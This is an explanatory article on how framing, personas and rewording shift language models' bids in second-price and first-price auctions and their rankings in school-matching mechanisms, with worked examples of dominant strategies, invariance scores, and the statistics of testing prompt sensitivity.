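# How Framing, Personas and Wording Change Language Models' Bids and Reports in Auctions and Other Mechanisms

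## Mechanisms, payoffs and changes that should not matter

A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that writes replies to written prompts. People now use these models to decide what to bid for an item, how to rank schools, or what price to accept from a seller. Economists have long studied such decisions, and for some of them they can prove which choice is best. These decisions are therefore useful for studying a known weakness of language models, which is that their answers often change with the wording of the prompt. If the best bid in an auction is $30, it is still $30 when the auction is described differently but the rules for who wins and what each bidder pays stay the same. If a model then bids $24, researchers can measure its error as $6.

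A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns participants' bids or reports into an allocation (who gets what) and, where relevant, payments. Examples include auctions and procedures that assign students to schools, though the latter usually involve no money. In a typical experiment, such as those in Zhu, Shah and Parkes's *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), the model receives the mechanism only as a short text that gives the bidder's name, the rivals, the rules, what the item is worth to this bidder and the format for the reply. A program then works out the winner and the payment from the bids, so the experimenter can rewrite the text without changing anything else.

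### The second-price auction

A bidder has a *private value* when what the item is worth to them does not depend on what anyone else knows or thinks about it. Someone who would pay at most $30 for a concert ticket has a value of $30. Winning at a price of $22 gives that person a payoff of $8, and losing gives zero. In the laboratory, the experimenter assigns the value. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, gave every model bidder a value and a single objective, to maximise expected profit. Without both, nobody could tell whether a low bid was an error or a sign that the bidder did not much want the item.

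In a second-price auction, everyone submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder does best by bidding their value for the item. Suppose a bidder values the item at 30 and considers bidding 25 or 35 instead. Of the rivals' bids, only the highest matters to this bidder.

| Highest rival bid | Payoff from bidding 25 | Payoff from bidding 30 | Payoff from bidding 35 |
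|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 27 | 0 (loses) | 3 | 3 |
| 33 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | −3 |
| 40 | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) | 0 (loses) |

Bidding 25 never lowers the price. When the rival bids 20, all three bids win at a price of 20. Bidding 25 instead of 30 changes the outcome only when the rival bids between 25 and 30, and the bidder then misses a profitable purchase. Bidding 35 instead of 30 matters only if the rival bids between 30 and 35, when the bidder wins but pays more than the item is worth.

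The same reasoning works for any numbers. Call the value v and the highest rival bid m. A winning bidder pays m regardless of their own bid, so winning is profitable when m is below v and unprofitable when m is above it. A bid of v wins in the first case and loses in the second. If m equals v, winning and losing both give zero. Bidding v is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice at least as good as any other whatever the other participants do. The economist William Vickrey published this argument in 1961. The bidder doesn't need to guess how many rivals there are, how clever they are or what they plan to do.

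Small errors cost little, however. If a single rival's bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50, bidding 25 instead of 30 costs the bidder 25 cents on average, and so does bidding 35. Such mistakes can persist because they rarely reduce the bidder's payoff.

People in experiments usually err by bidding above their value, whereas most of the models that Shah and colleagues found to deviate bid below it. The short plans that models wrote before bidding in Zhu and colleagues' experiments suggest a reason. The most common plan was to bid a little under value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense in other auctions, such as first-price ones.

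### The first-price auction

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Bidding one's full value guarantees a payoff of zero, since a winner pays exactly what the item is worth to them. To make a profit, a bidder has to bid below their value. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning.

In a first-price auction, how far bidders should bid below their value depends on their rivals. The standard benchmark assumes n risk-neutral bidders, meaning that they care only about average profit. Their private values are drawn independently, each equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum. Each bidder should then bid (n − 1)/n times their value. A bidder with a value of 30 should bid 15 against one rival, 20 against two, 24 against four and 27 against nine.

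Suppose all the rivals follow the formula. A bid of b then beats any one of them with a probability proportional to b, up to the highest bid a rival might make, and beats all n − 1 of them with a probability proportional to bⁿ⁻¹. Expected profit is therefore proportional to (v − b) × bⁿ⁻¹, which peaks where (n − 1)(v − b) = b, or b = (n − 1)v/n. Since every bidder is in the same position, nobody gains by departing from the formula while the others follow it.

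This is a weaker benchmark than a dominant strategy. A bidder who knew that the only rival would bid 12 should bid a cent more than 12, regardless of what the formula gives. A gap between a model's bid and (n − 1)/n times its value may be a mistake, or may reflect different beliefs about how rivals will bid.

### Deferred acceptance

Deferred acceptance matches students to schools. Students submit rankings. Each student then applies to their top choice, each school holds on to the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, and rejected students apply to the next school on their list. The process stops when no student is rejected.

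Three students, Ana, Ben and Cleo, are applying to three schools, X, Y and Z, which have one seat each. Ana's true order of preference is X, Y, Z. Ben's is X, Z, Y, and Cleo's is Y, X, Z. School X ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Cleo, while school Y ranks Ana first, then Cleo, then Ben. Z's ranking doesn't affect the result here. Each student first applies to their favourite school. X holds Ben and rejects Ana, and Y holds Cleo. Ana then applies to Y, which prefers her and rejects Cleo. Cleo applies to X, which keeps Ben, so she ends up at Z.

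Ranking X first did not lose Ana the seat at Y, because Y had accepted Cleo only provisionally. If she had played safe and ranked Y first, she would still have got Y. But if Ben's favourite had been Z, Ana would have got X by ranking truthfully and only Y, which she likes less, by playing safe. Playing safe can lose her a better school and can never get her one. Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for the students in general.

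Under the older "Boston mechanism", schools fill their seats permanently in each round. Cleo would have taken Y in the round when X rejected Ana, leaving Ana with Z. Students can therefore do better by playing safe, and Zhu and colleagues note that this difference was a key argument when Boston's public schools switched to deferred acceptance. Even so, some new doctors in the American residency match, which is also built on deferred acceptance, submit rankings that do not fit their own preferences.

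### Payoff-preserving changes

A *payoff-preserving change* is a change in the text given to a participant that leaves the actions, outcomes, payments and relevant information the same. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally for two-player games. Each action in the new description must correspond to exactly one action in the old, and corresponding pairs of actions must give each player the same payoff as before. For example, "Cooperate" may become "Option B" if the participant can tell which action the new label refers to. For auctions, the definition must also require that relevant information stay the same, because a bidder's best choice can depend on what the bidder knows about the item or the competition.

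The normative idea behind this is that a preference between options should not depend on how they are described. Tversky and Kahneman called this invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), and thought it so basic that theorists mostly assume it without stating it.

Some changes seem to preserve payoffs but fall just outside the class of changes that should not matter. An ascending clock auction, where the price climbs and each bidder says only "stay" or "exit", can have the same winner and price as a second-price auction. But it gives bidders different actions at different moments, so it changes the interface as well as the text. Translation can also change the instructions. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) used inherited prompt templates that listed penalties in all five languages, but the Arabic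 and Chinese versions told the model to maximise a reward. They sensibly treated the five languages as different stimuli.

A model can pass an invariance test and still bid badly. For example, a model that bids 10 in every auction, whatever the item is worth to it, will bid the same when the prompt is reworded. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues make this point about models whose behavior stays the same because they ignore the game. This is why it is important to compare bids with the correct bid as well as measure how much they change.

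### What a payoff-maximiser can ignore

Rewording that preserves meaning should never change how a payoff-maximiser acts, whatever the mechanism and whatever its beliefs or taste for risk. Examples include describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains, and quoting a price of $30 as 3,000 cents.

A true reminder about the rules should not matter to anyone who already understood them. One sentence Zhu and colleagues added to their second-price auction was "Your bid determines IF you win, not WHAT you pay." This follows from the rules, so a bidder who had worked through the table above would already know it. If the reminder moves a model's bid towards its value, the model had not been using the rules it was given, and its bidding has improved. In a first-price auction, the same sentence would be false and would misinform the bidder.

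Whether a bidder's risk attitude should change its bid depends on the mechanism. In the second-price table, the bid of 30 does at least as well as the others in every row. Timid and reckless bidders both prefer more money to less, so both should bid 30, and a prompt that makes the bidder "cautious" gives it no reason to bid lower. For the same reason, risk attitude should not change a truthful ranking in deferred acceptance. In a first-price auction, a lower bid means a better price but a smaller chance of winning, so risk attitude should affect the bid (a risk-averse bidder bids higher). This argument covers only attitudes to one's own gains. A bidder told to make rivals pay more has a reason to bid above value in a second-price auction, since a losing bid can set the winner's price.

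Whether a seller's message should affect a bid depends on what it tells the buyer and whether the buyer has reason to believe it. If the prompt fixes the value at 30, calling the item "a rare find" should change nothing. If the buyer has to estimate the value, an independent inspection report should move the estimate, but praise that any seller would write about any item should not. A credible notice that there are five bidders rather than three raises the first-price benchmark for a value of 30 from 20 to 24, but it should have no effect in the second-price auction with private values.

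### Instructions from the owner

Some of the text a model receives also comes from the person it acts for, and obeying that person is not in itself an error. Someone who values an item at 30 may write "never bid above 25" because of a cash limit that the prompt leaves out. The resulting bid is 5 below the benchmark, but it is what the person asked for. Scoring it as a failure would assume that the person wanted to maximize the experimenter's payoff formula.

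When an instruction is vague, it is harder to judge whether the model should have changed its bid. If the owner writes "you are a careful person" and the model drops its second-price bid to 25, carefulness about money doesn't justify the change, but the owner may have meant "bid low". Han and colleagues observe that persona instructions, which assign the model a character or attitude, have no well-defined prediction of zero effect to compare a change against. The cleanest experiments therefore state the objective outright, as Shah and colleagues did, and vary only text that has no bearing on it. It also matters a good deal who wrote the words. Lowering a bid because the owner asked for restraint serves the owner, who pays, but raising it because the seller wrote a lively description does not.

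### The human research behind the question

Psychologists first documented these effects in people. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 for certain and one with a one-in-three chance of saving everybody, and 72 percent took the certain option. Another group read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths, so that 400 people would die for certain under the first and there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die under the second. Only 22 percent of this group took the certain option.

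Another result in the same article is more relevant to auctions. Students faced two choices at once, one between gains and one between losses, and 73 percent picked a pair of options that together gave a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Another available pair was better, with the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When a different group saw the pairs already added up, all 86 students chose the better one. People choose the dominant option when they can see that it is dominant, but in a second-price auction it takes some work to see which bid is dominant.

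Labels alone can also shift behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Liberman, Samuels and Ross, in *The Name of the Game* (2004), had American students and Israeli pilots play a repeated version under one of two names. Players cooperated more in the "Community Game" than in the "Wall Street Game".

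The word "community" may change what people expect of each other rather than make them kinder. Someone who is happy to cooperate with a cooperator, and who knows that the other player has seen the same name, can reasonably treat the name as a clue to what that player will do. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports an experiment in which contributions were higher under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the classic result. The effect disappeared once the analysis controlled for players' beliefs. On this account, a label can carry useful information in a game where the best move depends on what the other side does. It carries none for a second-price bidder with a private value, because that bidder's best bid is the same whatever they believe about the others.

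Most economic models make a person's utility, the number that ranks outcomes from worse to better, depend on who ends up with how much. In *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) argue from this sort of evidence that utility must also depend on the language describing the choice. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split of some money and the other can refuse it and leave both with nothing, people refuse more often when the button reads "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it reads "reducing the proposer's payoff". Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass laid the formal groundwork in *Language-based Games* (2013), which defines utility on descriptions of the world. Players can then prefer one state of affairs to another only if their language can express the difference. For example, a shopper whose language has only price bands may see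 no difference between $59.98 and $59.99 but a large one between $59.99 and $60.

If that is right about people, some framing effects are not mistakes, because the description is part of what the person cares about. This defence applies less easily to a model bidding for somebody else. The owner of the $30 ticket budget receives a ticket and a bill, and neither changes because the prompt said "rival" instead of "fellow bidder". An owner who does care about such things can say so in the instructions.

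Other people may also choose the wording. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence*, a later review by Capraro, Di Paolo and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment with the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum to give to another. When receivers could choose the instructions that givers would read, a significant proportion of receivers chose wording likely to earn them more.

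## How to measure sensitivity to wording

### Errors in a bid or a ranking

The *signed deviation* of a bid is the bid minus the benchmark bid. In a second-price auction the benchmark is the bidder's value, so a model with a value of 30 has a signed deviation of −5 if it bids 25 and +5 if it bids 35. If it makes each of these bids once, its signed deviations average zero, the same as if it had bid 30 both times. The *absolute error* is the size of the deviation regardless of direction, so it averages 5 across the two bids.

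A signed average shows whether a model tends to bid above or below value, but it can make scattered bids look accurate because overbids and underbids cancel out. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.49 below value on average, but its average absolute error was $2.02. When the prompt explained what happens after a winning and a losing bid, the absolute error fell to $1.11, but the signed average did not improve. The paper calculates the two kinds of average from different sets of baseline auctions, so it is safest to compare each figure only with others of the same kind.

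A dollar of error also matters more when the right bid is $5 than when it is $50. To compare different kinds of auction, Shah and colleagues use a *scaled absolute deviation*, which divides the average absolute error by the average benchmark bid:

scaled absolute deviation = 100 × (average of |bid − benchmark|) ÷ (average benchmark)

If values are spread evenly between $0 and $49, the benchmark in a second-price auction, which is the bidder's value, averages $24.50, and an average error of $2.45 gives a scaled deviation of 10 percent. In a first-price auction with three bidders, the benchmark is two-thirds of the bidder's value and averages about $16.33, so the same error gives 15 percent. On this scale, the human bidders whose behavior Shah and colleagues reconstructed from published experiments deviated by 5.6 percent in second-price auctions and 24.8 percent in first-price ones. Dividing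 each error by that bidder's own benchmark would work less well, because someone with a value of $1 who bid $2 in a second-price auction would have a deviation of 100 percent.

For rankings, the usual measure is the *ranking error*, the share of pairs of options that the submitted ranking puts in the wrong order. Four schools form six pairs. A student who prefers W, X, Y, Z in that order and submits X, W, Y, Z has one pair wrong, an error of 17 percent. Moving W to the bottom puts three pairs in the wrong order, an error of 50 percent. The average in Zhu and colleagues' baseline was 4.2 percent, the same as if one student in four swapped a single neighbouring pair. The measure counts all pairs equally, although swapping the bottom two schools often doesn't change which school a student gets.

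Measuring ranking error also requires a complete ranking. Zhu and colleagues ran another version of the matching procedure that asked students yes-or-no questions about one school at a time and matched each student at the first yes. All four models had a recorded ranking error of zero, but a student who is matched after one answer provides no pair of schools to check. When they scored the individual decisions instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku made 16 errors in 194 decisions.

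### Change between wordings

The measures so far compare a model's choice with the right choice. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues define a score that instead measures how much the choice changes when the wording does. A researcher gives the model the same game many times under each wording and records how often it takes each action, which gives one probability distribution per wording. The score depends on how far apart these distributions are.

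The distance they use is called Jensen-Shannon divergence. Call the two distributions p and q, and let m be the average of the two. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from m is the sum, over all actions, of p × log(p/m). The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of that number and the same number for q. It is zero when the distributions are identical and log 2 (about 0.693) when they have no action in common. The invariance score is

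R = 1 − (Jensen-Shannon divergence) ÷ log 2

so 1 means that the wording made no difference, and 0 means that the model never took the same action under both wordings.

Suppose a model bids truthfully 30 percent of the time under one wording and 60 percent under another. The average distribution is 45 percent truthful and 55 percent not. The divergence of the first distribution from the average is 0.3 × log(0.30/0.45) + 0.7 × log(0.70/0.55), or about 0.047. For the second it is about 0.045. Their average is 0.046, and dividing by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.067, so R is 1 − 0.067, or about 0.93.

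That score seems close to perfect, even though the rate of truthful bidding has doubled. The divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap between the two rates, so moderate changes barely lower the score. It therefore helps to report the difference in rates as well (here, 30 percentage points), as Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues do for cooperation rates.

With more than two wordings, R uses the two that are furthest apart. Adding wordings can lower the score but never raise it, so a model tested on ten wordings will tend to score worse than an equally steady model tested on two. A model's score is its average over games. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues read their data off another study's charts and, to be cautious, multiplied every shortfall from 1 by 0.7. Without this correction, their published overall score of 0.783 would be 0.69.

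A more serious problem for bids is that the score ignores how far apart they are. Suppose a model bids $30.00 every time under one wording and $29.99 every time under another. The two distributions have no bid in common, so R is 0, the same as if the second bid had been $3. This could easily happen, since models often give the same bid every time they see the same prompt. Grouping bids into one-dollar bands doesn't solve the problem, because $29.99 and $30.00 may fall into different bands.

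It is better to measure the change in bids in units of money. If the model gives the same bid every time it gets the same prompt, the natural measure is the average absolute change in its bid for the same value when the wording changes, which is one cent in this example. If its bids vary from run to run, researchers can use the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average amount by which bids would have to move to turn the distribution under one wording into the distribution under the other.

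Neither measure of change indicates whether the bids are good. The table shows four imaginary models bidding in a second-price auction where the item is worth 30 to each of them.

| Model | Bid under wording 1 | Bid under wording 2 | Average absolute error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 24 | 30 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 27 | 33 | 3 | 6 |
| D | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Model A is invariant to wording but has the largest error. Model B is sensitive because it bids better under wording 2, so someone who wanted better bids would use that wording. Model C has the same error and the same change between wordings as B, but its bids are equally far off under both. Only the signed deviations (−6 and 0 for B, −3 and +3 for C) distinguish B from C. The change between two wordings can't exceed the sum of the errors under each, so a model that bids correctly under every wording is also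 invariant.

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest measuring competence in games with two actions by assuming that the log-odds of choosing an action equal λ times its advantage in expected payoff over the other action. A λ of zero means payoffs don't affect the model's choice, and a high λ means the model nearly always takes the better action. They report no results for this measure. It also requires an assumption about what the model expects the other player to do, and a second-price auction doesn't require that assumption.

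### A design with twenty changes of text

Much of the evidence about wording in auctions comes from experiments that Zhu and colleagues published in September 2026. They tested four older models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose these because they could follow the task but still made enough errors for a change of text to help.

Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 49, and bids could be any number of cents. The model wrote a short plan and then its bid. In the matching experiments, four students ranked four schools with one seat each, and the researchers aimed for 50 markets per treatment. The prompt also told students which schools most applicants seemed to favour. This information should not have affected their rankings, but it gave them a reason to second-guess their own preferences.

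Each treatment changed only the text explaining the rules. The auction analysis compares twenty treatments with the baseline. Four were primary: a statement that your bid determines whether you win, not what you pay; a walkthrough of the possible outcomes; an instruction to consider the worst case for each bid; and a restatement of the payment rule. The other sixteen were exploratory and included prompts about rivals' beliefs, personas with different attitudes to risk, and descriptions in terms of gains or losses.

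A later panel used stronger models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their baseline error averaged only 3 cents, compared with $3.20 for the older models. Helpful text could therefore barely improve their bids, but restating the payment rule made two of them bid worse. The older panel's results show that wording can matter, but they are a poor guide to how much it matters for a more capable model.

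### How much evidence there is

The number of bids in such an experiment can overstate the amount of evidence. Zhu and colleagues analysed 14,073 plans from second-price auctions, and about 40 percent were exact duplicates, with the same bid, of another plan by the same model for the same treatment and value. If a model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, asking it again provides almost no new information. The effective sample size is then closer to the number of different values drawn, which is at most 50. Removing the duplicates barely changed the main estimates, but standard errors that treat every bid as independent are too small.

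Each model was also run only once per treatment, so anything peculiar to a run would look like an effect of the treatment. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues treat their margins of error for individual models as descriptive. They also ran a conservative check on the pooled results that counts each model as a single observation, and the two main improvements were not statistically significant in that check.

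This failure is only weak evidence against the improvements. A permutation test of this kind usually flips the sign of each model's effect in every possible combination and counts how often the result is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. With four models there are 16 combinations. The real result and the one with every sign reversed always count, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, even if all four models improved a great deal.

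The statement that the bid does not set the price and the walk through the outcomes produced the two main improvements, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.017. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing. If researchers tested twenty treatments that did nothing, one would on average pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction adjusts for this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its position in the list. The result, called a q-value, estimates what share of findings would be false if the researcher accepted every finding at least that strong.

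The walk through the outcomes had the fifth-smallest of the twenty p-values, so its q-value is 0.017 × 20/5 = 0.068. The other statement had the fourth-smallest, which gives 0.075, but the procedure lowers this to 0.068 because a smaller p-value cannot have a larger q-value. Both therefore miss the 0.05 threshold. If the correction covers only the four primary treatments, both q-values fall to 0.034 and meet the threshold. Zhu and colleagues report the raw p-values and the q-values over all twenty. Since they singled out these treatments as primary, the improvements seem more likely than not to be real, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

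To show that a treatment had little or no effect, researchers can use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out effects larger than that margin in either direction. A large p-value isn't enough, since the experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Zhu and colleagues used margins of $0.50 and $1.00 for absolute error. The average error was $3.24 without the instruction to consider the worst case and $3.07 with it, and the test ruled out a change of more than $1.

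Even this result applies only to the average over the four models. Errors fell for Claude and Gemma but rose for Gemini and GPT-4o. Someone who uses one model needs that model's result, so a pooled finding of no effect is not enough.

### Why one wording is not enough

More bids can't fix another limitation of this design, which is that the researchers expressed each treatment in a single wording. A simple model shows why this matters:

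average error under a prompt = baseline + treatment effect + phrasing effect + sampling noise

The treatment effect comes from the idea the researcher wants to test, such as reminding bidders how the price works, while the phrasing effect comes from the particular words and would be different if the same reminder were reworded. With only one phrasing, the data contain the sum of the two effects, and the researcher can't tell how much is due to each. Collecting more bids doesn't separate them, because it reduces only the sampling noise.

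Suppose that phrasing effects follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1, a number invented for this example because Zhu and colleagues did not measure it. If two prompts have one phrasing each, the difference between them then has a standard deviation of about $1.41, however many bids are collected. The statement that the bid does not set the price lowered the average error by $1.25. Even if the statement itself had no effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur more than a third of the time with one phrasing of each prompt, and about once in 200 times with ten.

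Two of the treatments are almost paraphrases of each other, since the walk through the outcomes also mentions that the bid does not determine the payment. Both reduced the error, which is some reassurance that the result does not depend on one exact wording. Bids improved in all four model families, but this is less reassuring, because all of them read the same words and may have reacted to them in the same way.

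The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, as *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) recounts. Researchers tested people on a few words and drew conclusions about language in general, without allowing for the chance that other words would have given different results. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests of language models' mathematics. The usual remedy is a mixed-effects model, which treats the wordings in the experiment as a sample of all those the researcher could have used and widens the margin of error accordingly.

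Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that standard tests can find false differences between sets of prompts far more often than they should. They gave language models the personas of shoppers and asked whether they would buy a product that a customer had described. They then split 50 phrasings of the same message about sneakers into two sets and tested whether the shoppers preferred one set. Because both sets carried the same message, a test at the 5 percent level should have found a difference 5 percent of the time. In some settings, two standard tests found a difference more than 80 percent of the time. The tests assume that the shoppers' responses are independent, but a phrasing that raises one shopper's interest tends to raise the others' too.

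Their solution is to average over all the shoppers first, leaving one difference per pair of phrasings, and then flip the signs of these differences at random, as in the permutation test above. This gave about the right number of false alarms. The test needs at least six pairs to get a p-value below 0.05, because five pairs have only 32 combinations of signs, which makes the smallest possible p-value 2/32, or 0.0625. With one phrasing the p-value is always 1, so one of the paper's theorems cannot be right in implying that a single phrasing is enough if there are enough personas. For the same number of queries, 20 phrasings with 5 replies each detected real differences more often than 5 phrasings with 20 replies each, for nearly every model.

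Rewording a question can even reverse the direction of an effect. Mohammadi (2024), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked models to choose between a flight that cost $200 and took five hours and one that cost $350 and took two. The current version of the paper uses recent open-weight models, whose exact probabilities anyone can read. For the model Muse Glimmer, writing "only $200" raised the probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531. When Mohammadi repeated the comparison with 1,024 wordings of the question, "only" raised the probability in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and made no difference in 248.

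### Paraphrases and placebos

A sound experiment needs several paraphrases of both the baseline and the treatment, and they should differ by more than a few synonyms. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), replacing words with synonyms changed a model's results by about 3 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, while restructuring the clauses changed them by 8 to 28 points compared with other phrasings. Researchers also can't easily predict which wordings will be reliable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) coded 50 grading prompts for features such as length, syntax and layout, and none of these features reliably predicted how well the models would agree with each other.

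Paraphrases must also mean the same thing. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) points out that different answers are not a failure if the two versions could reasonably be read differently. Mohammadi excluded the rewording of "do you prefer" as "would you choose" for this reason. In an auction, the equivalent check is to work out who wins and what they pay from each version alone, then compare the results.

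Averaging over paraphrases can remove differences that come from phrasing. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) measured the gap between models' scores on English and Spanish versions of a science test. Averaging over more paraphrases of the answers steadily shrank the gap, from 4.4 to 1.9 points for one large model and from 4.0 to 2.7 for another. The spread between paraphrases matters too, because a company that will use one fixed prompt needs to know how badly that prompt could perform, which the average doesn't show.

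Newer models still have this problem on some tasks. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures how novel models' writing is, compared its original prompt with five rewordings. The correlation between the model rankings from each pair of prompts, where 1 means the same order, ranged from 0.58 to 0.97, with a median of 0.75. The wording therefore partly determined which model looked better. Other design choices can change results more than wording does. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) found that rewording a prompt changed its score by up to 13.3 percentage points, but switching between four designs of simulated participant changed it more in all four cases tested, by 3.2 to 24.4 points.

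Researchers also need to know whether the treatment changes a model's answers more than any other edit would. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9 percent of them. When they paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, the model changed its answer in 14.1 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Any edit that changes the gender also changes the words, so researchers can't tell from the first rate alone whether the model responded to the gender or the wording.

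One proposal is to treat a paraphrase as a placebo. It should change about the same share of the text as the real treatment, since larger edits are likely to have larger effects. In a reanalysis of an earlier study of how patients' gender and style of writing affect models' medical decisions, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant under this method. The method can still detect real effects, such as a clear gender bias in a task where models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

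Mohammadi found that adding four invisible characters to the flight question raised Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight exactly as much as adding the word "only" did.

When a treatment adds a sentence to an auction prompt, a suitable placebo is a sentence of similar length that has no bearing on the bid, such as "Please read the information above before you enter your bid in the requested format." Extra text can itself change a model's answers. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), a study of whether models give in to peer pressure, models abandoned 19.7 percent of their correct answers in a condition that only controlled for length.

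The direction of the changes matters as well as their size. If paraphrases move bids up or down by $1 at random and a "cautious" persona lowers every bid by $1, the average absolute change is the same, but only the persona lowers the average bid. Yang and colleagues use a regression on signed changes to detect effects like this.

Persona effects are also hard to separate from the effects of wording. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), two language models each rewrote 1,000 complaints in the styles of 36 personas. Persona effects that were the same for both rewriters explained only 1.58 percent of the variation in how a model treated a given complaint. Each rewriter wrote only one version of each complaint per persona, so the study could not separate any other persona effects from chance differences in wording.

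Testing more models helps only if they are different enough. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that rewording reduced the consistency of models' judgments by more than random variation between replies would explain. But counting closely related models as independent overstated the precision of the results by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. After correction for this, the results no longer supported a claim of a practically important effect on two of the four tasks.

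### Which words drive a choice

When several parts of a prompt change at once, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so testing each change alone doesn't show how much it contributed. Mohammadi measures each part's contribution with the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. A part's Shapley value is the change it makes when added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added.

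A model's choice between two options can be measured by its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of answering "A" to the probability of answering "B". Raising the price of Flight A by $150 lowered Muse Glimmer's log-odds of choosing it by 3.25 in the original wording. After ten small edits to wording and layout, the same price rise lowered them by only 2.50. The edits raised the log-odds by 0.50 at the original price, so the price rise and the edits together lowered them by 2.00.

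If we treat the ten edits as one block, there are two possible orders. The price rise contributes −3.25 if it comes first and −2.50 if it comes second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is −2.875. The edits contribute +0.50 if they come first and +1.25 if they come second, so their Shapley value is +0.875. The two values add up to the total change of −2.00.

The full version of this, which Mohammadi calls the *edit game*, counts each edit separately. Ten edits and a price change can each be present or absent, which makes 2,048 prompts. For two of the four models, the edits together received more credit than the $150 price change on half of the 16 flight questions. For the other two, the price change received more credit on three-quarters of the questions.

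His *word game* divides credit for the answer to a single prompt among the prompt's words. It replaces every word with an underscore, then restores the words one at a time, repeating this for 1,000 random orders. The *attribute share is* the proportion of all credit, ignoring direction, that goes to the facts about the products. For Muse Glimmer's answer to the flight question, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2 percent. The largest contribution came from the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with A or B.

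All four models chose the better flight, with a probability above 0.9, whenever one was better in one respect and no worse in the other, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model mostly ignored the flights. The prompt had 49 pieces, so the four facts about the flights would receive only 8.2 percent of the credit if it were spread evenly. Their share also depends heavily on how the researcher divides up the prompt. For Qwen 3.8 27B, the median share was 19.1 percent when each word counted separately and 64.7 percent when everything except the four facts counted as one piece.

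The word game also relies on prompts full of underscores, which nobody would write. Removing a price or travel time from the complete question changed Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, several times the Shapley value of that fact. The Shapley values are smaller because a price means little when most of the words around it are missing. The edit game seems more useful for studying sensitivity to wording, since its prompts are all complete questions that a researcher might have asked. It also needs fewer prompts than the word game, which takes about 50,000 for one question.

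Mohammadi has tested the method only on choices between two options, but the edit game would work for auctions if the bid in dollars replaced the log-odds. The edits could be paraphrases of the rules and a $5 increase in the bidder's value. If a model bids correctly in a second-price auction, the method would credit the increase in value with exactly $5 and each paraphrase with zero.

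## Rewording the rules and adding reasoning instructions

### Text added to a second-price auction

Adding a few sentences to the prompt can cut a model's bidding error by more than a third, but other additions that look just as helpful can raise it by a quarter. Zhu and colleagues found both effects in the four older models they tested in second-price auctions. The table gives the average absolute error in dollars without and with each text. The baselines differ slightly because the researchers compared each text with the baseline auctions that best matched it.

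| Text added to the prompt | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| Your bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | 3.20 | 1.95 |
| The outcomes set out as two paths, winning and losing | 3.20 | 1.29 |
| All bidders are rational, and all of them know this | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| Rule out bids that are never better than some other bid | 3.24 | 2.88 |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | 3.24 | 3.07 |
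| Consider each bid that rivals might make | 3.24 | 3.28 |
| The payment rule restated as a "price to win" | 3.20 | 3.55 |
| Think about what rivals expect you to do | 3.16 | 3.87 |
| Predict what rivals will do | 3.16 | 3.93 |

The evidence is strongest for the first three texts and the last one, but none of these four effects is significant in the conservative check that counts each model as one observation.

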